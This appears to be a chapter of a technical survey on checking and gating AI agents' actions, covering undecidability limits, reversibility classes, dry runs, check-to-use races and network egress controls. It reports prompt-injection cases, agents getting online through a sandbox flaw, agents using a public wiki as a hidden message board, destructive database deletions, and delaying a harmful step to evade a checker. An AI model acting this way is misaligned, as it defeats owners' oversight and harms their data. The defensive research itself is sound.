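Unlike a monitor, a checker that receives a whole plan can analyse the text and draw conclusions about every way the plan might run. Schneider's theorem does not cover that kind of analysis, but a different limit applies when the plan contains a program, as in the fourth step of the database move, where the agent installs its own software on the rented servers.

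A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in a finite time. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem is undecidable: no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack. Properties of a program's text, such as its length, remain easy to check.

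Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. They construct a program that first runs another program T on an input I, and then calls a routine that harms people. T is isolated and cannot hurt anyone, so the combined program does harm exactly when T stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore show whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the perfect test cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained, assuming it could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world.

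In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge accepts the theorem but points out that it only rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers have to assess particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary subroutines, because designers could build a very capable system that does not. It concedes that a particular program may still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

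Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs in areas such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence under such restrictions could not help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. The remaining disagreement is about how much useful work a restricted system can do, which computability theory cannot settle. Moving a database requires only a few kinds of operation, so restrictions would make the system only slightly less useful to its owner. They would reduce its usefulness much more if the task were open-ended research.

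*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems from verified parts. A designer would start with a finite set of components that provably have some desired property and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it. The designer can build infinitely many systems this way, all with that property. In one of the paper's designs, a judge function examines each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a safe default.

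The filter works only if the model always finishes its computation and the judge function captures what people want. Melo and colleagues consider the second condition the main practical difficulty. Running the model in a loop, as agents do, can also break the guarantee, because the loop may never end and the judge function was defined for one output at a time. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

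That solves the problem of endless loops, but acceptable steps can also cause harm in combination, such as reading the customer table and then emailing the contractor. The designer has to prove that the property still holds when the parts are combined, because approving each part separately does not prove this.

### Narrow effects in arbitrary programs

This difficulty remains even when "harm" is defined narrowly. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues treats harm as a single named routine, and it works just as well if that routine is replaced by a command to delete the customer table. No checker can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever delete the table. Hamlen and colleagues make the same point with a rule against writing to a disk's boot sector, the part that a computer reads when it starts. Although this event is very specific, predicting it for arbitrary programs is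 as hard as the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. A migration script could check these numbers in order and delete the customer table if it finds a counterexample. The script would be safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind for up to a million steps, and it passed at every length he tried.

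A narrow definition still helps because it specifies the event to detect. If the script deletes the table, a checker monitoring it will detect the deletion at once, although the checker cannot always confirm that a safe script will never delete the table. If "harm" were left undefined, the checker might miss a violation even while it was happening.

Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes these questions decidable in principle. If a script may run for only an hour, the checker can run it in a sandbox for an hour and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives before the time runs out is wrong. Limits on memory help even less, since a machine with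 m bits of memory has 2^m possible states.

Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a trial run of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a run of 32 steps missed only 0.2%. Runs of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. Random programs are a poor model of what an agent writes, so these rates do not apply to real plans. They suggest that short trials can catch many accidents, but a planner can deliberately evade the checker by delaying the harmful step.

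### Three ways to get a reliable answer

The owner can restrict the language the planner writes in. A plan for the database move might consist only of operations such as read, rent, copy, email and delete, each with its arguments written out in full. The language would allow a loop over 12 named tables but no open-ended loops, and no operation would run code supplied by the planner. A checker can then find every deletion by reading the plan once. The agent could not express the step that installs its own software unless the owner had added an operation for installing a particular approved program. The guarantee depends on each operation doing only what its name suggests.

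The language for writing rules also needs restrictions. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. An algorithm can determine this if the counters only go up and each is compared only with a fixed limit. Such counters are enough for spending caps and for a rule such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access".

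Sometimes a plan has to include a script, perhaps to convert the data into a new format. The checker can then treat anything in the script that might be a deletion as a deletion. It would block the Goldbach script because the script contains a delete command, whether or not the command would ever run. It would also block a script that builds its commands from downloaded text, since those commands could be anything. This check is sound, meaning that it never passes a plan containing the effect it tests for, provided its assumptions hold. The Linux verifier applies the same principle to small programs that extend the operating system's core, allowing only those it can show to be safe.

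Over-estimation produces false alarms, and crude over-estimation produces many. Pérez-Acle tested a check that accepted a program only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it, using very small model programs for which he could work out every correct answer. The check never accepted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it accepted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three states to five.

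More careful analysis would accept more of the safe scripts, but no sound check can accept them all. For example, a script could search for a proof that the checker accepts it and delete the table if it finds one. A sound checker must reject this script, so the script never deletes anything and is therefore safe.

An owner does not need a checker that accepts every safe plan. Let O be the set of plans that the business needs to run, A the set that the checker accepts, and P the set that is actually safe. Pérez-Acle's requirement is

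O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The checker must accept every plan in O and nothing outside P, and it may accept or reject the remaining safe plans. If routine migrations all follow a simple template that a program can recognise, and the template allows nothing unsafe, the checker can meet this requirement by accepting every plan that fits the template. A script outside the template would then go to a person, unless the planner supplied a proof of safety that the checker could verify.

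The remaining option is to enforce the rule while the plan runs. The owner puts the gate in front of the database's delete command and lets the script run any computation. When the script tries to delete the table, the gate looks up the latest test of the copy and allows or refuses the command. This works even if nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. As Hamlen and colleagues explain, monitors can enforce rules that are undecidable in advance because they act only when the forbidden event is about to happen.

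Waiting can cost the company money, because by the time the gate blocks the deletion, the company has rented 40 servers and copied its data, and it may have to pay for both sites while someone repairs the copy. A gate also cannot guarantee what happens after an action it has allowed. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Once the payment has gone through, the gate cannot retract it or produce the confirmation. The gate also fails if the agent can reach the data by another route, such as the provider's account settings, or can alter the gate's records.

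Even so, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that run-time monitoring best combines practicality with demonstrated safety improvements, but that its guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence. Refusing an action can even help the agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a fixed check on each action raised task success on one benchmark because it stopped the agent from silently corrupting data it needed later.

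For the database move, the owner could use a restricted language for the plan, so that the checker finds the unlisted contractor before anything runs. A conversion script would go through an over-estimating check. The deletion would be tested in the preview and again at execution, because the copy could become faulty or out of date in between.

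## Previewing actions that cannot be undone

Whether the deletion of the old customer table can be undone depends on what someone saved beforehand and who can restore it. A preview for irreversible actions therefore has to examine the means of recovery as well as the command.

### What recovery requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat an action as reversible only if the earlier state can be recovered, which has three requirements. Someone must have recorded that state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write it back without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may contain every old value in a table, but it is little use to an agent without permission to write those values back.

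Whether an action can be undone can depend on how the agent carries it out. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's database, gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its website. The same deletion made through its programming interface was immediate and permanent, as a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about data that another customer lost on 13 April. The PocketOS agent used the programming interface. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made that way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

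Data can also survive where its owner can't reach it. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, alexeyondata describes how Anthropic's coding agent deleted an online course platform's database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot the owner couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Neither the agent nor the owner could have restored it without Amazon, so a checker should not have counted that snapshot as a means of recovery.

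### Restoring and compensating

Some actions have no exact inverse but do have a remedy that people will accept. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four groups. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating a file can be exactly reversed by deleting it. Booking a ticket is compensable because the agent can cancel it and pay a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. The scheme follows the saga, a method from 1980s database research that divides a long transaction into steps and gives each one a compensating action.

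In the database move, the company can restore the old table from a good copy. It can only compensate for renting the 40 servers, since cancelling them stops the bill but does not refund the hours already used. Compensation can also take a lot of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of a finished season that represented months of work. Editing the season again would partly remedy the loss, but it would not recover those months.

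Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable planner cannot make recovery easier once the agent has acted, because planning cannot undo an action such as sending an email. This follows from their definitions and is not an experimental finding. In practice, an owner who wants easier recovery has to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps until the rest of the work has succeeded.

### Five classes of reversibility

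Waghmare and Sufi turn the idea into a system called Reversibility Classes, which assigns each tool call to one of five levels before it runs. The last column of the table shows how the levels apply to the database move.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside the agent | Act | Read the customer table |
| R1 | The actor can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the owner | Change a private settings file after saving it |
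| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Rent servers that the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Create a key that gives access to the new servers |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Delete a table that has no copy |

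The classifier looks up each tool's class in a record, without using a language model. The record assigns the class according to the tool's broadest effect. Rules that depend on a call's arguments can then assign a different class to a narrower use. For example, if a file-editing tool has an option to display an edit without saving it, a rule can lower calls with that option to R0. The first matching rule applies. Waghmare and Sufi advise that a rule that lowers the class should recognise a specific safe form, not merely the absence of an alarming word. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

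Many agent tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP tool can carry hints from its maker, such as "read-only" or "destructive". If a tool has no record, the classifier uses these hints, provided the owner trusts their source. Without trusted hints, it assigns R4, so the gate delays calls to an unfamiliar tool instead of letting them through. By default, the gate asks a person about R2, R3 and R4 calls and leaves the agent's existing permissions in force for the rest.

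In Reversibility Classes, an owner can lower a call to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The owner must declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The classifier then requires confirmation that the save succeeded before the call runs, and returns the call to its original class if the confirmation does not arrive. The classifier doesn't make the backup or check that it is complete, and a backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure. Fokou's Parallax also saves state before destructive steps.

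The system also has a session guard that takes account of earlier steps. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any later call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an allowlist.

### How the classes performed on recorded runs

The registry of records covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It lists 333 as having no effect and places 115 of the remaining 203 in R4. Waghmare and Sufi drafted these labels with AI assistance and describe them as provisional.

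To compare the session guard with simpler gates, the researchers worked out where each gate would have paused for confirmation in 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attacks through planted instructions, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of these successes to a particular action.

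| Gate | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard stopped 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule with only nine more requests, but this is weak evidence about reversibility. All 11 came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, and the guard stopped them because it treated a web request as a way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reads, the guard stopped only 18 attack actions, the same number as the read/write rule. Its advantage therefore came from tracking the flow of data. The guard also did not reduce interruptions. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request, and people who receive requests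 this often may stop reading them.

Saving state first would have done little to reduce that burden. It would have removed one request from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs that contained an attack. The researchers could restore all 15 files in a simulation, but the example shows that exempting reversible actions can mostly benefit a hijacked agent.

The registry's labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed in batches, and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Because the only reviewer was a co-author who could see the AI's suggestions, the 51% match rate does not measure the registry's accuracy. However, the review moved 30 of the 31 tools that the registry labels R1 to classes where the default gate would require approval. Many of the disagreements were about whether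 an outsider might observe the change and who could carry out the recovery.

### When recovery does further damage

Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery procedures, and several failed in ways that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. In one test, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and a colleague then edited another. Restoring the whole file from the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. If both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

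In the database test, an agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, so the undo looked successful, but it also destroyed the new row. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, a command that steps back by one version removed a colleague's later work from the branch and left the agent's change in place. In another Git test, undoing a change made during an unfinished merge restored the files but erased Git's record that a merge was in progress.

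Restoring a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. These failures show that a recovery test must check whether legitimate work done after the action survives. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, so they are not evidence of how often recovery fails in general.

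A recovery command needs its own preview. The incident in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* apparently began with a small error. While trying to fix it, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

### Searching for an inverse sequence

A declared class does not specify how to recover from an action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for the recovery steps before it allows an action. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. The gate then works backwards through a proposed sequence of actions, starting with the most recent, and looks for an inverse of each. It checks any conditions against the current database records, not the agent's account of them.

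Each inverse receives a score between 0 and 1. Let w be the rule-writer's confidence in the inverse, and let L be the share of value that compensation fails to recover. The score φ is then

φ = w for an exact inverse,

φ = w for an inverse that depends on a condition, if the condition holds, and 0 if it does not,

φ = w × (1 − L) for compensation.

An action that is irreversible or has an effect outside the system scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it cannot find a complete inverse sequence.

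The calculation is easy to do by hand for part of the database move. The weights here are invented.

| Step | Inverse | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 40 servers | Cancel them and lose 10% of the cost | 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) | 0.855 |
| Copy the data | Delete the copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the old table | Restore it, if a tested copy exists | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The lowest score is 0.855, so the plan passes. If nobody has tested the copy, the deletion scores 0 and so does the whole plan. If cancelling the servers would lose 20% of the cost, the rental scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and POLAR rejects the plan even though the data is safe.

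Taking the minimum prevents several easy steps from hiding a dangerous one, but it ignores how losses add up. Forty steps that each lose 10% of their cost score the same as one such step. The order of recovery matters too. Reversing the plan means restoring the old table, then deleting the copy, then cancelling the servers. If the restoration failed without an error message, the next step would destroy the last good data. POLAR does not run this reverse sequence, and Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis that people can inspect, with no proof that recovery will work.

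They tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, attempting 150 runs for each model and domain with and without the gate. The table gives the average reward on airline tasks without POLAR, from 0 to 1, followed by the change with POLAR in each domain.

| Agent model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
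| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The two strongest agents earned less reward in five of their six combinations, which is a poor sign for owners of current frontier models, which are far more capable than any in the table. In retail, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because they affect people outside the system. Customers often have good reason to request these, which probably explains much of the loss.

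Task reward does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless. A refusal can raise the reward by stopping an agent from making the wrong booking, whether or not the agent could have reversed the booking later. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment gives no evidence that searching for an inverse works better than refusing changes in general.

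### Dry runs

A dry run lists the changes a command would make without making them. Terraform, HashiCorp's program for managing servers, databases and networks, has a widely used dry run. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains, the program reads the current state of the equipment, compares it with the configuration the user has written, and lists what it would create, change or delete. It can produce the list in a form that other programs can read, so a gate could search it for database deletions.

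The list is accurate only if the tool has accurate information about what already exists. Terraform keeps a state file that records which equipment it manages. The owner of the course platform had left this file on an old computer, so when the agent did a dry run on the new one, Terraform listed everything as needing to be created. The owner was surprised by the length of the list and stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates. While clearing these up, the agent unpacked an archive from the old computer and replaced the state file with one that described the real platform. It then ran Terraform's destroy command, and the owner let it proceed, believing it would delete only the duplicates. A new dry run would have listed the production database for deletion, and anyone who read the list could have stopped the command.

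The owner now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally. An automated gate could make some of the same checks. It should at least refuse a dry run that skipped reading the current state, since HashiCorp warns that this can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. Even an accurate dry run lists only changes to the equipment Terraform manages, so it would omit the forgotten billing system that still reads the old customer table.

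Terraform can also save a plan to a file. If the user later applies it, Terraform performs only the changes listed in the file, according to HashiCorp. The agent therefore cannot get approval for one set of changes and then carry out another. Other people can still change the system in the meantime.

### Changes between preview and execution

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it still held. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks for agents and found that 56 were open to this problem. When they combined the check and the action into a single tool, the average delay between them in one environment fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The shorter delay makes an accident or an attack less likely but still possible.

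The delay is longer when the agent has to think. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes browser agents that spend several seconds or more interpreting a page while the page continues to change, and proposes another check immediately before each action. In *Look Before You Leap*, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after the text had shifted by just one line, while edits that searched for the text they were meant to replace failed without corrupting the file. An approved deletion should likewise identify its table by something that won't later refer to a different table.

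*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to close the gap in PostgreSQL, a common database system. In the tests, another program changed the data at the worst moment, just before the agent's write. Some of these changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit record, did not matter.

| Check before the write | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
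|---|---|---|
| Separate check, followed by the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if the record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Test the safety conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was no better than no check, because every change arrived after it. In a more realistic test with random timing, it let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes. So an owner could see it work for months and still have no protection from someone who can time a change to arrive after the check.

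Version numbers can also fail when the system takes them from the agent's own proposal. This led to an unsafe write in 4.9% of decisions, because some models wrote down a different number from the one they had seen. The rate fell to zero when the software recorded the number itself.

Testing safety conditions during the write works only for conditions that someone has specified. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their rules omitted, and all five got past the checks every time. One involved deleting a file that another job had started using after the agent's check. Making the delete command search for such uses stopped the deletion when the new use was already on record, but failed in all 100 trials in which the other job was still recording it. With a lock that made the job and the deletion take turns, none of the 100 deletions was unsafe, and the median deletion time rose only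 from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

A refusal should also include the reason. When Zheng and colleagues told small models only that the version had changed, and let them read a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The gate would block the repeated attempts anyway, but each one takes time.

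### Applying this to the old customer table

The safest option is to change the plan so that the agent renames the old table and withdraws access to it, then waits a month before deleting it permanently. The owner can reverse the first two steps in moments. If the forgotten billing system still needs the table, it will fail during that month, when the problem is still easy to fix.

Before the permanent deletion, the gate must check that the company can recover the table without help from its cloud provider. The best evidence is a trial restoration. The owner of the course platform now runs one every night, loading the latest backup into a new database and counting the rows in one table. For the customer data, the trial should compare whole rows rather than count them. Recovery also requires a procedure for merging the old data with the new, because customers will have changed their details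 in the new table by then, and copying the old table over it would erase those changes.

The timing is harder because the two tables are in different parts of the world. The gate can lock the old table, check that nothing still uses it and delete it in a single transaction, but that lock does not protect the copy. In a similar setup tested by Zheng and colleagues, one system confirmed the agent's permission and another performed the write, and 9.1% of attempts were unsafe because the permission had disappeared in between. The company can avoid this by backing up the copy in a form that nobody, including the agent, can alter or delete for a fixed period. The gate then tests the backup and allows the old table to be deleted only within that period.

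*Cordon* (2026) extends the same principle to a whole task. It adds a boundary before any irreversible effect, where a checker can examine the steps together. For the move, the renamed table would stay in place until the checker had reviewed everything from the first rental to the final switch. If any condition fails, the company only pays to store an unused table for a little longer, so the owner can set strict conditions.

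## Previewing data and connections that leave the system

Unlike a deleted table, which a backup can restore, leaked customer data can't be taken back, so an egress check has to run before the data leaves. It can test whether a plan opens any connection to the outside, or whether protected data would reach someone who isn't allowed to have it.

A program can answer the question about connections by watching the network, without understanding the data. But the answer doesn't distinguish downloading a software update or copying the customer table to the new data centre from leaking that table to a stranger, because all three count as connections. The question about protected data is closer to the owner's concern but harder to answer. The checker has to know where the contents of a message came from, even after the agent has summarised or reformatted them, and who can read the message at the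 other end.

### Turning the network off

The simplest method is to give the agent no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this as the default for Codex, the company's coding agent. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the restriction, and Codex must ask before running a command that needs the network. In OpenAI's cloud, Codex can go online during setup to install the software a task requires, but the agent then works offline. Any passwords or keys configured for the setup are removed before the agent starts.

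This kind of block works whatever the agent or its user intends. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Anthropic's coding agent instructions that looked routine but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had little basis for flagging the request as suspicious because it came from the user, but blocking the connection would have stopped every attempt.

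Agents often need information from the web, and saved copies can supply some of it. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* ("Even the defences were not enough"), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet (Ginzburg, 2026), reports that OpenAI now also trains its advanced models in a closed environment with saved web content. But the company admits that it cannot yet completely disconnect its infrastructure from the internet.

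An offline machine may still be linked to machines that are online. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that, during a security test, models without direct internet access had got online through a previously unknown flaw in a shared store of software packages. An owner who relies on a network block therefore has to examine every internal service the agent can reach.

### Listing permitted destinations

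The database move needs network access, so its owner might use an allowlist of destinations. Codex can send an agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that inspects each connection and refuses any destination not on the list. The list starts empty and applies to any program that the agent's commands start. If a destination is both allowed and banned, the ban applies. Turning on network access without the proxy lets the agent connect to any destination, so the owner has to turn on both.

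According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's own staff use Codex with a proxy that allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A program can apply such a list instantly, but a destination's name may not reliably show where data will go. Whoever controls a domain name can change the numerical address it leads to, possibly after the check. Codex looks up the address before connecting and blocks the connection if the address is not public. OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends that owners who expect such attacks add controls at a lower level of the network.

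Restricting the agent to reading doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only the types of request that normally retrieve information, but such a request can still leak private data if the address it requests contains that data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that a trusted site may also redirect the agent to another site.

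OpenAI's fix resembles the rule in Chrome that permits only known, public addresses. A separate program collects addresses from the public web without access to any user's conversations. The agent can open these addresses automatically, since they are unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or get the user's approval. This protects only against leaks through the address itself.

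Some agents have also written to sites they were only allowed to read. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's agents had read-only access to the web but communicated with one another through a public wiki. Reuters reports in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used wikis as message boards.

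Finally, an allowlist permits everything that a listed site can do. Anthropic learned this from an outsider's report about Cowork, its agent for office work. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's account with Anthropic. The agent cannot work without connecting to Anthropic, so Anthropic's domain was on the allowlist and the upload went through. Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Its proxy now checks that each request to Anthropic uses the credentials issued for the current session.

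The database owner faces the same problem at step 3. Many companies use the same cloud provider, so a rule that permits the provider's domain would also permit copying data to a stranger's storage. The rule has to specify the company's own account and the storage location.

### Labels that follow the data

An allowlist does not check what a message contains. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling each piece of data and passing the label on to anything made from it. The session guard in Reversibility Classes is a crude version because it treats every message as suspect after the agent has read data.

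Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a finer version called FIDES. Each label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. Let S be the set of people who may read some data, and R the set who would receive it. The agent may send the data only if

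R ⊆ S,

which means that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Suppose that a user asks an agent to summarise two emails and send the summary to Bob. The user, Alice and Bob may read the first email, while the user, Bob and Carol may read the second. Both are untrusted, because an outsider could have written them. FIDES would handle the task in three steps:

1. The planner asks for the emails. FIDES stores their text and gives the planner only a placeholder, so instructions hidden in an email do not reach the planner.
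2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored text. FIDES stores the summary under another placeholder. Its permitted readers are {user, Alice, Bob} ∩ {user, Bob, Carol} = {user, Bob}.
3. The planner asks to send the summary to Bob. FIDES confirms that the request and the choice of recipient came from trusted instructions and that Bob is a permitted reader. It then inserts the summary and sends the message.

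FIDES would block sending the same summary to Alice, who isn't allowed to read the second email. A hostile email could still make the summary wrong or empty, but it could not determine who receives it.

Without the placeholders, the emails would enter the planner's context, and everything the planner did next would inherit their labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a context's label can quickly become too restrictive this way. Sometimes the planner still has to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can then restrict the second model to answering yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can influence that answer, but one bit is too little to carry new instructions.

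### Security and task results for FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the four simulated workplaces in AgentDojo. With no flow rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES when it used placeholders but did not enforce the rules. With the rules enforced, no attack succeeded against either agent, so the rules provided the guarantee. In tests without attacks, the placeholders let the agent complete more tasks under those rules.

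| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four environments. The ordinary agent completed 42% under the same kind of rules and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the rules grew from 8 points to 16. Some of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

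The security result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but an owner does not know in advance where an attack will appear.

The attacks are also out of date. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that all the models it evaluated resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks with no rules in force, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much protection the rules add for such models. The main reason to use the rules is that they would still work if a new attack fooled the model.

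FIDES also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something from its choices. As with the scheduling assistant, the leak depends on what the agent would have done with different data. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter rule because it would essentially stop the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this compromise, arguing that the guarantee is weakest where data can also serve as instructions, and that leaks through an agent's choices can be made efficient.

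### Labels for shell commands

FIDES was designed for tools with predictable effects, such as sending an email. Many agents now work mainly through a shell, which runs text commands and can start almost any program. Flowsh, built by Kim and colleagues, runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts, rather than trying to predict what it will do. Flowsh then gives everything the command produces a label that combines the labels of those sources.

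Flowsh keeps changes to files in a temporary layer until the command finishes. If the changes satisfy the rules, or the user approves them, Flowsh applies them to the real files. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it and counts even a read-only request as a possible leak. The labels stay with saved files, so an agent that stores confidential data in one session cannot send it out freely in the next.

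Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol to compare Flowsh with several fixed sandboxes. They also built 19 attacks, assuming the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model does after it reads the hostile text. They ran one set of tests with a simulated user who answered every approval request correctly, and another in which nobody could approve anything.

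| Method | Tasks completed, with approvals | Requests per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything permitted | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Fixed allowlists | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Read-only files, few sites | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

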